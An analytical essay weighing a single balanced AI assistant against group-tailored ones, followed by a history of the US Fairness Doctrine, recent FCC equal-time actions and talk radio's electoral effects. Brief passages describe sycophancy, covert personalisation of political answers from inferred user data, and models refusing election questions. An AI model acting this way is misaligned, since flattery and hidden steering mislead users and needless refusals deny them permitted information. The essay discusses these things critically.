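# One impartial AI assistant or many tailored to different groups

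## The choice and the terms needed to judge it

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude political questions. Some have a plain factual answer, like the date of an election. Others depend on values as well as facts, and the company behind the assistant has to decide how it should answer them. The company can offer a single balanced assistant, which is one AI model that gives every user the same even-handed treatment of contested political questions. Or it can offer group-tailored assistants, which are models or settings that answer from the values of one community, party or type of user. Radio and television regulators faced a similar decision in the twentieth century, and countries settled it in different ways.

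Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise.

A balanced assistant would explain that a higher minimum wage raises pay for low-paid workers who keep their jobs, that it raises employers' costs, and that economists disagree about how many jobs a given increase destroys. It would give the cases for and against, each in terms its supporters would accept, and let the user decide.

Asked whether the minimum wage should rise, an assistant built for supporters of a left-wing party would say yes. It would lead with rents and food prices, and treat the risk to employment as a reason to phase the rise in slowly. An assistant built for supporters of a right-wing party could use the same studies and say no, leading with small firms and young people looking for a first job. Every sentence in both answers could be true. Slant, the degree to which content favours one political side, can come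 entirely from what an answer stresses or leaves out.

With a menu of viewpoints, the user picks an outlook, such as trade unionism, free-market economics or Catholic social teaching, and the assistant argues from it. The user can then pick another and compare the arguments.

The last design uses covert personalisation, which means adapting answers to what a system has inferred about the user, without the user asking for it or being told. The assistant looks balanced from the outside, but it uses a record of earlier conversations to choose what to put first. It opens with payroll costs for a user who owns a café and with rent for a user who once mentioned a union meeting.

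Researchers use "alignment" to mean the fit between an AI system's behaviour and human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that we should ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". The café owner may be pleased with her answer, but if it leaves her with no idea why half the town disagrees with her, her fellow voters may be worse off.

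### How many people ask

Estimates of how many adults in the United States use AI chatbots for election information run from 8% to 40%. The low figure comes from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October, shortly before the 2026 midterm vote. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that most of the 8% used them to learn about candidates or issues. The high figure comes from two American non-profits, the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, compares the two figures and attributes the gap to how the question was asked.

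Pew's question was about one election, while the polling firm Verasight asked about politics in general. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), 56% of 1,000 adults answered that they never used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who do. That is hard to reconcile with *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which found that in February only 49% of adults used chatbots at all and 13% used them to get news. For both results to hold, nine in ten chatbot users would have to be consulting them about politics. Verasight's wording probably explains much of the discrepancy, because it presumed use by asking people their reason for using chatbots to follow politics and listing "never" as one of the options. The 40% is hard to reconcile with the 49% for the same reason, unless many respondents were counting the AI summaries that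 search engines now place above their results.

Other surveys cover planned use of chatbots or their use for news. In a May poll of registered voters, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) found 15% at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. In August 2025, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% of adults got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely, so the total could be reported as 2%, 9% or 25%, depending on the cut-off. The share has risen since, as Haner (2026) reports in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*; 57% of the people who ever get news this way think they run into inaccurate information at least sometimes.

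The 8% is the safest figure for deliberate use in a single election, and represents some 20 million people. Many more come across AI-written political text without looking for it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read AI summaries in search results, and 62% of the voters in the May poll expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates. For Britain, the newsletter post *voters are using ai to fact check* cites a figure that combines both kinds of use. Around the Scottish election, one in five UK adults reported using an AI chatbot or AI search service for election information.

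*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarises work by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, who found that political questions made up between 5% and 18% of queries in two collections of conversations, one from Grok and one from ChatGPT. Most of the people asking these questions wanted facts, and far fewer wanted a judgement, such as whom to vote for. The minimum-wage question is therefore of the rarer kind, but an assistant's design makes the most difference to how it answers such questions.

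### How an assistant acquires a political character

A language model begins as a predictor of text. Its developer trains it to guess the next word across an enormous body of writing, and the result can continue a union leaflet as readily as an employers' press release. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, describe the steps that turn this into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on demonstrations, which are sample requests paired with good answers. After that come human ratings. Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one, and from many such choices the developer fits a scoring system, usually on the assumption that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

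1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two answers' scores. Further training then pushes the model towards answers that score highly.

On a political question, this can turn a modest majority among raters into near unanimity in the model's answers. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer in favour of a higher minimum wage, and 40 prefer an answer against. The gap in scores that fits those choices is ln(60/40), about 0.41. In the standard set-up, training multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, a common setting, and the model started at even odds, it will give the preferred answer about 98% of the time. Bao and colleagues warn of this loss of minority views, and cite research in which ChatGPT's cultural profile did not match that of any real population.

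Training on ratings can also push an assistant towards balance, if raters like answers that lay out both cases. But if they prefer answers that agree with them, it produces sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy.

Written instructions are a much easier way to change a model's answers. The system prompt is text that the company places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A one-line instruction to present the main positions on contested policies and recommend none can change the minimum-wage answer overnight, and deleting the line can change it back. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen collection of texts, such as a party's manifestos and speeches. The model then tends to keep the outlook of those texts even when no instruction calls for it.

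Memory tailors an assistant's answers to individual users. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy explain that ChatGPT condenses earlier conversations and uses them to adapt later answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory switched off, models often still receive the user's full name, general location and usage data. Most audits of political answers miss the effects of memory and user data because auditors send their questions through a programming interface, which is rather different from the product the public uses.

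### Three kinds of pluralism in one model

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives three definitions of what it could mean for a model to do justice to people who disagree. The definitions suit different purposes.

An *Overton* model answers a question x with the window W(x), the set of all reasonable answers, either as a list or as one answer that combines them. The name comes from the Overton window, the political scientists' term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be verified conclusively or if the overwhelming majority of people from all backgrounds would accept it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. On the minimum wage, the window would surely include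 "raise it" and "leave it alone". Whether it includes "abolish it and subsidise low wages instead" depends on how much evidence or agreement an answer needs to count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues suggest several methods for deciding this, including surveying people, grouping their answers and setting a minimum level of support.

A *steerable* model takes a question together with an attribute, such as a value, a school of thought or a population, and gives an answer that faithfully reflects that attribute. Party assistants and menus both depend on this ability. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also treats personalisation as a form of steering, since the model steers to one user's values. The definition does not specify who does the steering, so it covers both a viewpoint the user picked and one the system inferred without telling the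 user. Sorensen and colleagues point out that someone must also decide which attributes to allow, and that a broad label invites stereotyping. Catholics, for example, do not all hold the same view of wages.

A *distributional* model gives each answer with the same probability as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population favours a rise, 60% of the model's replies will too. This is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for real respondents. It makes a strange adviser, because a user who asks once gets one side, effectively at random. It also requires a reference population, and a product with users all over the world has no obvious one. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that the usual training reduces this kind of pluralism, as one would expect from the 60–40 calculation.

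The single balanced assistant is closest to the Overton model, and engineers have made some progress in building one. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, queried several models, each tailored to a community, and used another model to summarise their outputs into one balanced answer. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training one small model to produce such answers directly.

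### Accuracy, balance and impartiality

A weakness of the Overton definition is that an answer can count as reasonable because many people believe it, whatever the evidence. Sorensen and colleagues allow for extra restrictions from above, and they acknowledge that a badly drawn window leads to false balance, treating a weak claim as equal to a strong one.

Accuracy means that statements match the evidence and are made with no more confidence than it supports. Balance means giving opposing sides similar space and a similarly fair hearing. Impartiality means not favouring a side, which in practice means holding every side's claims to the same standard.

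Suppose opponents of a rise in the minimum wage argue that most people who earn it are teenagers, when official figures show that most are not. An assistant that aims only at balance would present this claim alongside the other side's best argument. An accurate one would correct it, which removes an argument from only one side and makes the answer lopsided. The answer can still be impartial, provided the assistant would correct a false claim from supporters just as readily. But a reader who opposes the rise sees only this answer and cannot check how the assistant treats the other side. Some disputes over bias start when two people judge the same text by different standards.

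### Why broadcasting is the nearest precedent

In media regulation, internal pluralism means that each outlet must carry a variety of views, while external pluralism means that each outlet may take a side and the variety lies across outlets. A single balanced assistant follows internal pluralism, and a set of party assistants follows external pluralism. A menu puts external pluralism inside one product. Covert personalisation has no real counterpart, because no broadcaster could send each household a different bulletin while letting it believe that its neighbours had heard the same one.

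Broadcasting is a better comparison than newspapers, which in most democracies have been free to take sides and so mainly show how external pluralism works. Broadcasters have operated under both principles, by law, for decades. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required them to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. Britain still holds broadcasters to due impartiality, which means not favouring one side, to a degree that suits the subject and the programme. Other countries gave religious or political communities their own airtime. The markets are also similar, since scarce frequencies once limited audiences to a handful of stations, and a handful of companies now supply most assistants. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini, with every other chatbot below 20%. One difference is that anyone can record a broadcast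 and complain about it, whereas an assistant writes each answer for one person in private.

People who argue over broadcasting rules worry about a few recurring harms, most of which concern the public sphere, meaning the places and media in which citizens encounter each other's arguments about public affairs. The public sphere includes a television debate on the minimum wage and the argument at work the next morning, which depends on people having seen the same debate.

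Fragmentation is the splitting of a public into audiences that no longer share facts, topics or arguments. People can disagree without being fragmented in this way. Two voters who dispute how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate still share a topic, but they would have little to dispute if one had heard only about rents and the other only about payrolls. External pluralism carries the more obvious risk of fragmentation.

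Capture means that a government, party or owner controls an outlet, a model or a regulator and uses it for its own ends. It threatens both arrangements. If everybody uses one assistant, whoever captures it can tilt its answer on the minimum wage for a whole country. With many assistants, each capture reaches fewer people, but a party that commissions an assistant controls it from the start.

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful speech because a rule makes it burdensome or risky. If a regulator could fine a company for every unbalanced answer about the minimum wage, the company might find it cheapest to have its assistant decline the subject. Bode and Groome report that some models already refuse election questions. They also note that no federal law governs the use of AI in elections, so those refusals may come more from the companies' own caution than from any rule.

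## The US Fairness Doctrine, 1949 to 1987

For almost four decades, United States law imposed internal pluralism on radio and television. The rule grew out of an earlier ban on editorials by broadcasters. In 1939 the Yankee Network, a regional chain that often criticised President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, applied to renew the licence of WAAB, its station in Massachusetts. Mayflower Broadcasting, owned by a disgruntled former Yankee employee, applied for the same licence. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, renewed Yankee's licence after the network promised to stop airing editorials. The FCC's chairman, James Fly, wrote in the *Mayflower* decision of 1941 that "the broadcaster cannot be an advocate."

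Samples and Matzko (2020) note in *Social Media Regulation in the Public Interest* that the decision suited Roosevelt, and that by the end of the decade station owners were avoiding editorials in general. The FCC had not wanted this, and in 1949 it issued a new report that let owners air their own opinions as long as listeners heard other opinions too.

The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985), written after the agency had turned against the rule, states the resulting duties most clearly. A station had to cover controversial issues of vital importance to its community and provide a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on any controversial issue it aired. Neither duty required equal time. The station chose the issues, speakers and format, and it could air the reply in a different programme on a different day, because the FCC judged the station's programming as a whole.

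The doctrine covered only "major" or "significant" viewpoints. A station that ran an editorial against a higher minimum wage had to present the case for one, but not the case for abolishing wages. A government agency made the final decision about which views were significant. The designer of an Overton model faces the same problem when deciding which answers are reasonable.

Two narrower rules gave particular people a right of reply. One protected anyone whose honesty, character or integrity a station attacked while discussing a controversial issue. The other protected candidates when a station endorsed their opponents.

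### Complaints and what they cost

Listeners had to take a complaint to the station first. If the station's answer did not satisfy them, they could write to the FCC with evidence that its programming had neglected one side. Most complaints went no further. When one looked well founded, FCC staff asked the station to justify its programming and reviewed the recordings. James McKinney, who ran the bureau responsible, said at a hearing in 1985 that his staff decided whether an issue was controversial in a town that might be 2,000 miles away, judged which side each passage favoured, and timed the two sides with stopwatches.

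The FCC seldom ruled against stations. *Substantive Media Regulation in Three Dimensions* (Magarian, 2008), a law-review article broadly sympathetic to the doctrine, cites a count for 1980 in which the FCC decided against broadcasters in six cases out of more than 20,000 complaints. The agency enforced the duty to cover important issues even less. It found only one station in breach, in 1976, for ignoring a dispute over strip mining in West Virginia.

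A station that lost a fairness complaint usually had to broadcast more material for the neglected side, in time it could otherwise have sold. In 1963 the FCC considered the case of a station in Cullman, Alabama, that had offered supporters of the nuclear test ban treaty a chance to answer their critics, but only if they paid. The FCC ruled that a station that had aired one side in a sponsored programme, and had not covered the other elsewhere, could not leave the other side out just because nobody would pay for it. After that, a station that sold time to one side of a ballot campaign might have to give the other side time for free.

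Winning could be expensive too. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, faced a complaint about its coverage of a bond issue for a world's fair. The FCC took 20 months to clear the station, which spent at least $20,000 on lawyers and 481 hours of its executives' and journalists' time. Spokane's three television stations reported combined profits of about $494,000 in 1972, so the legal bill was roughly an eighth of an average station's annual profit. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending a prize-winning documentary on abuses in private pensions.

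The worst risk for a station was losing its licence. By the time of the 1985 report, television stations had to renew theirs at least every five years and radio stations every seven. The FCC had called strict adherence to the doctrine the "sine qua non" of renewal. It hardly ever denied renewal on these grounds, but a few cases were enough to make owners take the threat seriously, because they could lose the whole business.

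### *Red Lion* and *Tornillo*

In November 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a book against Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which in 1969 unanimously upheld the doctrine and the personal attack rule. Its argument in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* has five premises:

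1. More people want to broadcast than there are frequencies to go round.
2. The government therefore has to license some speakers and turn others away.
3. A licence does not give its holder a constitutional right to keep everyone else off the frequency, so the government may require the holder to share it.
4. The First Amendment, which protects free speech and a free press, also protects the public's access to a range of ideas. In broadcasting, the rights of listeners come before those of station owners.
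5. The doctrine gives listeners more debate on public issues than they would get without it.

If all five premises hold, the doctrine serves the First Amendment. Critics of the first premise pointed out that ink and paper are also scarce, and later that cable had multiplied the number of channels. The FCC came to doubt that the third premise followed from the second. In 1985 it argued that a shortage of frequencies may explain why stations need licences, but does not show why the government should supervise what they broadcast. Magarian argues that the rule is better justified by the licence itself, which the government had always treated as a public trust.

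The fifth premise is a factual claim, which the justices accepted on the FCC's word. They called the danger that stations would drop controversial subjects "at best speculative" and added that they could reconsider if experience showed otherwise.

Five years later the Court reached the opposite conclusion about newspapers. In *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974) the justices unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that had criticised them. They wrote that editors who faced a penalty for printing criticism might decide that "the safe course is to avoid controversy", and that the choice of what to print belonged to editors in any case. The Court had asked for evidence of a chilling effect in broadcasting but presumed one in print. This difference is hard to defend on the facts. As the FCC later pointed out, a compulsory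 reply ought to inhibit a broadcaster more than a newspaper, because a station has limited airtime and cannot make room for the reply the way a newspaper can by adding a page.

The legal scholar Lee Bollinger argued for keeping both rulings anyway. Since nobody could be sure whether regulation or the market would serve public debate better, he thought it prudent to regulate one medium and leave the other free, so that each could make up for the other's faults.

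An AI assistant looks more like a newspaper than a broadcaster. Its maker needs no licence and doesn't use up a frequency that another company could have used. A few companies dominate the market because powerful models are expensive to build, but the Court heard much the same argument in *Tornillo*. Defenders of Florida's law said that newspaper ownership had become concentrated and that hardly anyone could afford to start a rival, and the justices did not think this justified the law. An American court would therefore probably strike down a statute that ordered every assistant to give contrasting views on the minimum wage.

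*Tornillo* doesn't fit AI assistants perfectly. An assistant can easily add the opposing case in a paragraph, so the worry about space largely disappears. The worry about editors remains only if courts treat a company's training choices and hidden instructions as editorial judgement. Samples and Matzko, who oppose this kind of regulation, cite the media scholar Philip Napoli's list of other grounds on which courts have accepted rules for a medium, such as its pervasiveness or its use of a public resource. Regulators could try those. *Tornillo* limits what the government can compel, but a company may still choose balance, and the government can ask for neutrality as a customer, as it now does when federal agencies buy AI models.

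### Who used the rule, and against whom

Defenders of the doctrine usually begin with WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi. During the 1950s and 1960s its owners censored news of the civil rights movement and broadcast editorials against racial integration without airing any reply. They would not show black and white teenagers dancing together on the station's music programme. A coalition led by the United Church of Christ challenged the station's licence. The FCC renewed it twice, and the federal appeals court in Washington reversed the decision both times. In the 1970s a biracial civic group took over the station and, in Magarian's account, made it a model of even-handed reporting. These facts are undisputed, but the church and the judges deserve more credit than the FCC. The appeals court's 1966 ruling that ordinary viewers and listeners could challenge a renewal mattered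 as much as the doctrine did.

The case of WXUR, near Philadelphia, is more awkward for the rule's defenders. Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist preacher with a large radio following, controlled the station. Its programmes were often abusive, but it also broadcast a great deal of argument. The FCC's hearing examiner thought it "almost inconceivable" that any station could have aired more varied opinions, and recommended renewing its licence. WXUR lost the licence after the commissioners overruled the examiner in 1970, finding that guests who disagreed with the station's moderators had to speak in a hostile setting.

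People still disagree about what this case proves. In 1985 the FCC cited WXUR as a station it had silenced in the name of fairness, but acknowledged that the appeals court had upheld the decision on other grounds. The dissenting judge, David Bazelon, thought the public had plainly lost access to information and ideas. The United Church of Christ, by contrast, told the FCC that if the doctrine had moderated the extreme right-wing broadcasters of the 1960s, it had served its purpose.

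In the 1960s, Democrats used the doctrine against conservative broadcasters. In 1963, during a fight with these broadcasters over the nuclear test ban, President Kennedy told his new FCC chairman, "It is important that stations be kept fair." Samples and Matzko describe how the White House secretly organised a citizens' committee that demanded reply time and threatened stations with complaints. The same committee had asked for free time in Cullman. In the 1964 election campaign, the Democratic National Committee used this method for Lyndon Johnson and obtained some 1,700 free broadcasts in the final weeks. According to Magarian, the journalist Fred Friendly documented that a publicist had monitored right-wing programmes for the administration, and that the Democratic National Committee had in effect paid for the book that made Fred Cook a target. The party's efforts thus helped give rise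 to *Red Lion*, the doctrine's major court victory.

The campaign's effect is less certain. Samples and Matzko credit it with pushing conservative programmes off hundreds of stations, but the administration also used tax audits, and nobody knows how many stations would have kept the programmes if they had faced only complaints. They also write that in the 1960s the FCC enforced its strengthened rules only against stations with conservative programmes. That claim is hard to reconcile with a 1967 ruling against WCBS-TV in New York, in which the FCC found that cigarette advertisements presented one side of a controversial issue, the desirability of smoking, and that the public should hear the other side. Magarian adds that even opponents of the doctrine tended to accept that the FCC had enforced it without open political bias. The best-documented abuses were by people who organised complaints,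 and they could succeed without winning a ruling.

Richard Nixon's staff studied the Kennedy precedent. In October 1969 Jeb Magruder, a White House aide, counted 21 occasions in about thirty days on which the president had demanded action over unfair news coverage. Magruder thought these scattered protests were useless and proposed an official system for monitoring the networks through the FCC, followed by official complaints.

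His surviving memorandum makes his intention clear, but the results are harder to judge. Another aide, Charles Colson, met the heads of the networks in 1970 and reported that they were "very much afraid of us", but he was describing his own success to his superior. In 1972 the White House proposed holding local stations responsible for bias in network programmes when their licences came up for renewal. Newspapers and NBC protested, and the administration dropped the plan. Meanwhile, the Democrats invoked the doctrine to demand time to answer Nixon's televised addresses, which was much closer to its original purpose.

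### The evidence for a chilling effect

Mark Fowler, the FCC's chairman in the 1980s, had argued in print that the market should decide what stations broadcast. The agency opened an inquiry and received formal comments from more than a hundred parties. In 1985 it concluded that the doctrine reduced coverage of controversial issues, although in 1974 it had found "no credible evidence" of this effect.

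The FCC first argued that the doctrine gave cautious station managers an incentive to air only the minimum coverage of controversial issues. A station could meet its duty to cover important issues with very little programming, because the agency presumed compliance. But it had to air contrasting views on every controversial issue it covered, including issues it had been free to ignore. Each extra programme on a disputed subject therefore increased the risk of a complaint, while leaving it out added almost no risk.

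Broadcasters cited cases in which they said the doctrine had discouraged coverage. A radio station in southern California dropped a series on religious cults because of what a complaint might cost, and a Pennsylvania station dropped one on the Jewish organisation B'nai B'rith for the same reason. A Houston television station invited a former city official to talk about police pay and cut the part where he went on to discuss firefighters. The National Association of Broadcasters, the industry's lobby, collected 45 such cases. Dan Rather, then the anchor of CBS News, recalled that reporters at his first large radio station had worried about the FCC, while those at the newspaper that owned it had not.

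The most persuasive evidence came from groups that wanted to keep the doctrine. Two of them, the National Rifle Association and the Glass Packaging Institute, complained that stations refused their advertisements on ballot measures for fear of having to give the other side free time. The Public Media Center, which helped activists file complaints, described a case in California. When an industry group began advertising against a deposit on bottles, the measure's supporters wrote to all 500 stations in the state. They demanded two free advertisements for every paid one, and suggested that stations could avoid this by refusing to sell any time. Fewer than a third of those stations sold time to the industry.

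Other parts of the record are weak. The broadcasters' association found in a 1982 survey that only 45% of responding stations had aired an editorial in the previous two years. That figure means little without a comparison, since many small stations would have had no one to write editorials whatever the rules were.

The doctrine's defenders, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Media Access Project, a public-interest law group, objected that broadcasters were serving their own interests. The FCC replied that a station had no reason to lie about avoiding controversy, because it was admitting a possible breach of its duties. But the admission carried little risk in 1985, because the FCC's chairman was known to oppose the doctrine.

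The defenders also argued that many stations feared obligations the law did not impose. The FCC had the stronger argument here, because if a manager cancels a programme after misreading a complicated rule, the audience still loses the programme. Likewise, if an AI company has to guess what a regulator means by balance and withholds answers the rule allows, its users will still lose those answers.

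Another possible remedy was to enforce broadcasters' duty to cover important issues, so that avoiding those issues would also carry a risk. The FCC rejected this because it would draw the government further into editorial decisions.

The agency never estimated the doctrine's net effect, the question the Supreme Court had left open in *Red Lion*. It counted the programmes that stations had dropped but did not weigh them against the replies that stations had aired. The Public Media Center's own stories are mixed. In another campaign, an anti-nuclear group complained about the largest station in its area. By the next evening, every station that had carried the industry's advertisements was running the group's for free, so listeners heard an argument they would otherwise have missed.

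Magarian defends the doctrine by citing gains of that kind and Bollinger's claim that it influenced how broadcasters saw their job well beyond the few cases the FCC pursued. Nobody had measured that influence either. Magarian concedes a good deal to the critics and suggests how a revived doctrine might avoid the old abuses. Congress would define the duties much more precisely, the personal attack rule would not return, and government officials would be barred from filing complaints or arranging for others to file them. That ban would have stopped Magruder's plan for official complaints, but not the Democratic National Committee's campaign, because a party committee is not part of the government.

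### Veto and repeal

The FCC left the doctrine in place in 1985, unsure whether Congress had made it part of the Communications Act through a 1959 amendment that mentioned the duty to air conflicting views. In 1986 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had not. Congress then passed a bill to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it in June 1987 on First Amendment grounds.

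That August the FCC abolished the doctrine in *Syracuse Peace Council*, a case that began with a complaint about advertisements for a nuclear power plant. The FCC concluded that the doctrine was unconstitutional and did not serve the public interest. In 1989 the appeals court upheld the decision on the public-interest ground alone, so *Red Lion* remains good law, although the rule it upheld is gone. The two rights of reply lasted until 2000, when the same court ordered the FCC to drop them. The growth of talk radio after 1987 is a better test of the chilling effect than anything broadcasters had said earlier.

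### What the FCC can still do

In the 1985 inquiry, supporters of the doctrine argued that repeal would not protect broadcasters from political pressure, because officials would still have other ways to apply it, including licence renewals. The FCC answered that this was no reason to keep a dangerous one. Both points were reasonable, but events in 2025 and 2026 have confirmed the supporters' warning.

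The FCC can still use its news distortion policy, which dates from the 1960s, to act against a station that deliberately distorts its coverage of a significant event. The agency has traditionally wanted evidence from outside the broadcast, such as an instruction from management, and has rarely found a violation. In January 2025 its new chairman, Brendan Carr, revived a complaint about how CBS had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential candidate. That September he raised the policy again, along with the possibility of fines and lost licences, over remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. ABC suspended Kimmel's show for several days.

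The equal-time rule, which Congress wrote into the Communications Act of 1934, covers candidates rather than issues. If a station gives airtime to one candidate, it must offer comparable time and placement to every rival for the same office. Since 1959 the law has exempted genuine newscasts, news interviews, news documentaries and live coverage of news events. In 2006 FCC staff decided the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* counted as news, and other talk shows assumed theirs did too.

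The FCC (2026) rejected that assumption in guidance issued on January 21. The agency wrote that the Leno decision covered only Leno's programme, and that it had seen no evidence that interviews on any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the exemption. To be exempt, a programme must choose its guests because they are newsworthy, and not for "partisan purposes". The guidance followed a count by the Media Research Center, a conservative monitoring group. The Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions* reports that the group found late-night shows had hosted 31 Democrats and no Republican elected officials in the second half of 2025. A gap that wide suggests slant in the choice of guests, but it does not show a breach of the equal-time rule, which applies only to people who are running for office.

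The guidance soon affected what viewers saw. In February, CBS's lawyers warned Stephen Colbert's *Late Show* about an interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas. Colbert said they had forbidden him to broadcast it. CBS said they had only advised him that stations might have to offer equal time to Talarico's rivals, including Jasmine Crockett, another Democrat. The show put the interview on YouTube, where the equal-time rule does not apply.

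ABC's daytime talk show *The View* became the test case. The network asked the FCC to confirm that the programme was exempt, and on May 22 the agency invited public comment, according to *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. ABC mainly argues that the FCC settled the matter in 2002, when it ruled that *The View* qualified. *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'* (Noveck, 2026) reports that the public sent in more than 77,000 comments and that, by ABC's account, most supported the show. The FCC holds that an exemption depends on what a programme was like when the exemption was granted. In August ABC's owner, Disney, sued to stop both the inquiry and an early review of the network's licences, according to *Desperate* (Fondacaro, 2026).

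Tani (2026) found in *'The View' throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* that *The View* had been booking fewer candidates since February, without waiting for a ruling. Bookings also depend on the election calendar, but 2026 was an election year, when a political talk show would normally book more candidates.

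## Radio, television and voters after the repeal

From August 1987, American radio and television stations could take sides on public issues without having to air a reply. Conservative talk shows spread across AM radio within a few years, and Fox News followed on cable in 1996. There is good evidence that partisan programmes changed votes, but much weaker evidence that the repeal produced those programmes, because radio was changing in other ways at the same time. Many people still attribute the programmes to the repeal. A page from MIT about the media historian Heather Hendershot, for instance, credits it with enabling the rise of Rush Limbaugh, the most successful of the new hosts, "and Fox News shortly thereafter".

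### Did more talk mean more variety?

In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, the economists Hazlett and Sosa (1997) tested whether the doctrine had discouraged stations from discussing public affairs. If it had, stations should have aired more of this discussion after the repeal. Their data came from an industry yearbook that lists each format, such as country music or news, that a station airs for more than 20 hours a week.

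A companion article, *"Chilling" the Internet?* (1998), reports that news, talk and public affairs made up 4.3% of formats on AM radio in 1975, still only 6.7% in 1987, and 27.6% by 1995. Hazlett and Sosa also looked at FCC guidelines that, until 1981, expected AM stations to give 8% of their airtime, and FM stations 6%, to something other than entertainment. Dropping those guidelines had little effect on how much news and talk stations aired, but AM stations added a great deal once they no longer had to air contrasting views. This is what the FCC's 1985 argument would predict.

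This evidence lacks a comparison group, because the rule ended for every station on the same day. FM stations also gained the same freedom but barely used it, with informational formats rising only from 4.6% to 7.4% over the twenty years. Hazlett and Sosa explain that FM's better sound suited music, while talk lost little by being on AM. That is surely right, but it means the repeal alone was not enough to produce talk radio.

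Their method also counts station formats and ignores the opinions broadcast. A station that starts carrying the same host as hundreds of others adds to the total but not to the range of opinion. Pienkny (2025), in *From the Dial to the Aisle*, reports that the number of talk stations rose from 127 to 633 in the ten years after the repeal, while listening to talk radio grew by only 38% between 1987 and 1998. Many of the new stations shared programmes. Limbaugh's alone was on 610 stations by 1993, with more than 17 million listeners a week.

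The shared programmes were mostly conservative. According to On the Media's *How Conservative Talk Radio Came to Dominate the Airwaves*, 17 of the country's 20 most popular talk hosts are conservative and one is progressive. In the same programme, the historian Brian Rosenwald explains that radio executives expect listeners to want one kind of talk from a station, just as they want one kind of music. He says that before Limbaugh, hosts held varied political views and mostly kept them to themselves.

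The volume of coverage on AM radio clearly rose after the repeal, which is part of the evidence the Supreme Court had found missing in *Red Lion*. But we cannot tell from Hazlett and Sosa's figures whether listeners heard more contrasting views or fewer. Commercial talk radio mostly presented one side, so it was a poor form of external pluralism.

The audience changed too. Pienkny used a long-running national election survey to compare people who had heard about campaigns on the radio with people who had not. Before 1987, the two groups were about equally likely to be Republicans. Over the following decade, the radio listeners became clearly more Republican. That looks like fragmentation, although we cannot tell from the survey whether radio converted its listeners or attracted people who already agreed with it.

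### Counties where talk radio had room to grow

Comparing places that have a lot of talk radio with places that have little can't separate conversion from attraction. Stations add conservative hosts where they expect conservative listeners, so those places would probably have voted Republican anyway. Pienkny therefore looked for what economists call an instrument, something that predicted where talk radio would grow but had no other bearing on how people would vote. Pienkny chose the share of radio listening that already went to talk in 1980.

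Talk radio had more room to grow in markets with plenty of music and hardly any talk. Where talk was already popular, a new show had to compete with hosts whom listeners knew. Across 152 radio markets, which cover 576 counties and two-thirds of the US population, each extra percentage point of talk in 1980 predicted about half a point less growth by 1995.

Pienkny then compared how the counties voted before and after the repeal. In simplified form, the calculation is

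Republican share = county's usual level + state's trend + β × (predicted talk growth × after 1987) + controls,

where "after 1987" is 1 for later elections and 0 for earlier ones. The number β measures how much further a county moved towards the Republicans for each point of predicted growth. Because every state has its own trend, the comparison is between counties in the same state.

In presidential elections, the quarter of counties with the most predicted growth shifted 4.1 points further towards the Republicans than the quarter with the least. The difference was 3.9 points in Senate elections and 5.8 in elections for the House of Representatives. The shift had appeared by 1992 and was still there about thirty years later. Turnout showed no clear change, which suggests that talk radio persuaded voters and did not simply bring more Republicans to the polls. Republican House candidates also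 became more conservative in areas with high predicted growth, while Democratic candidates there did not change appreciably.

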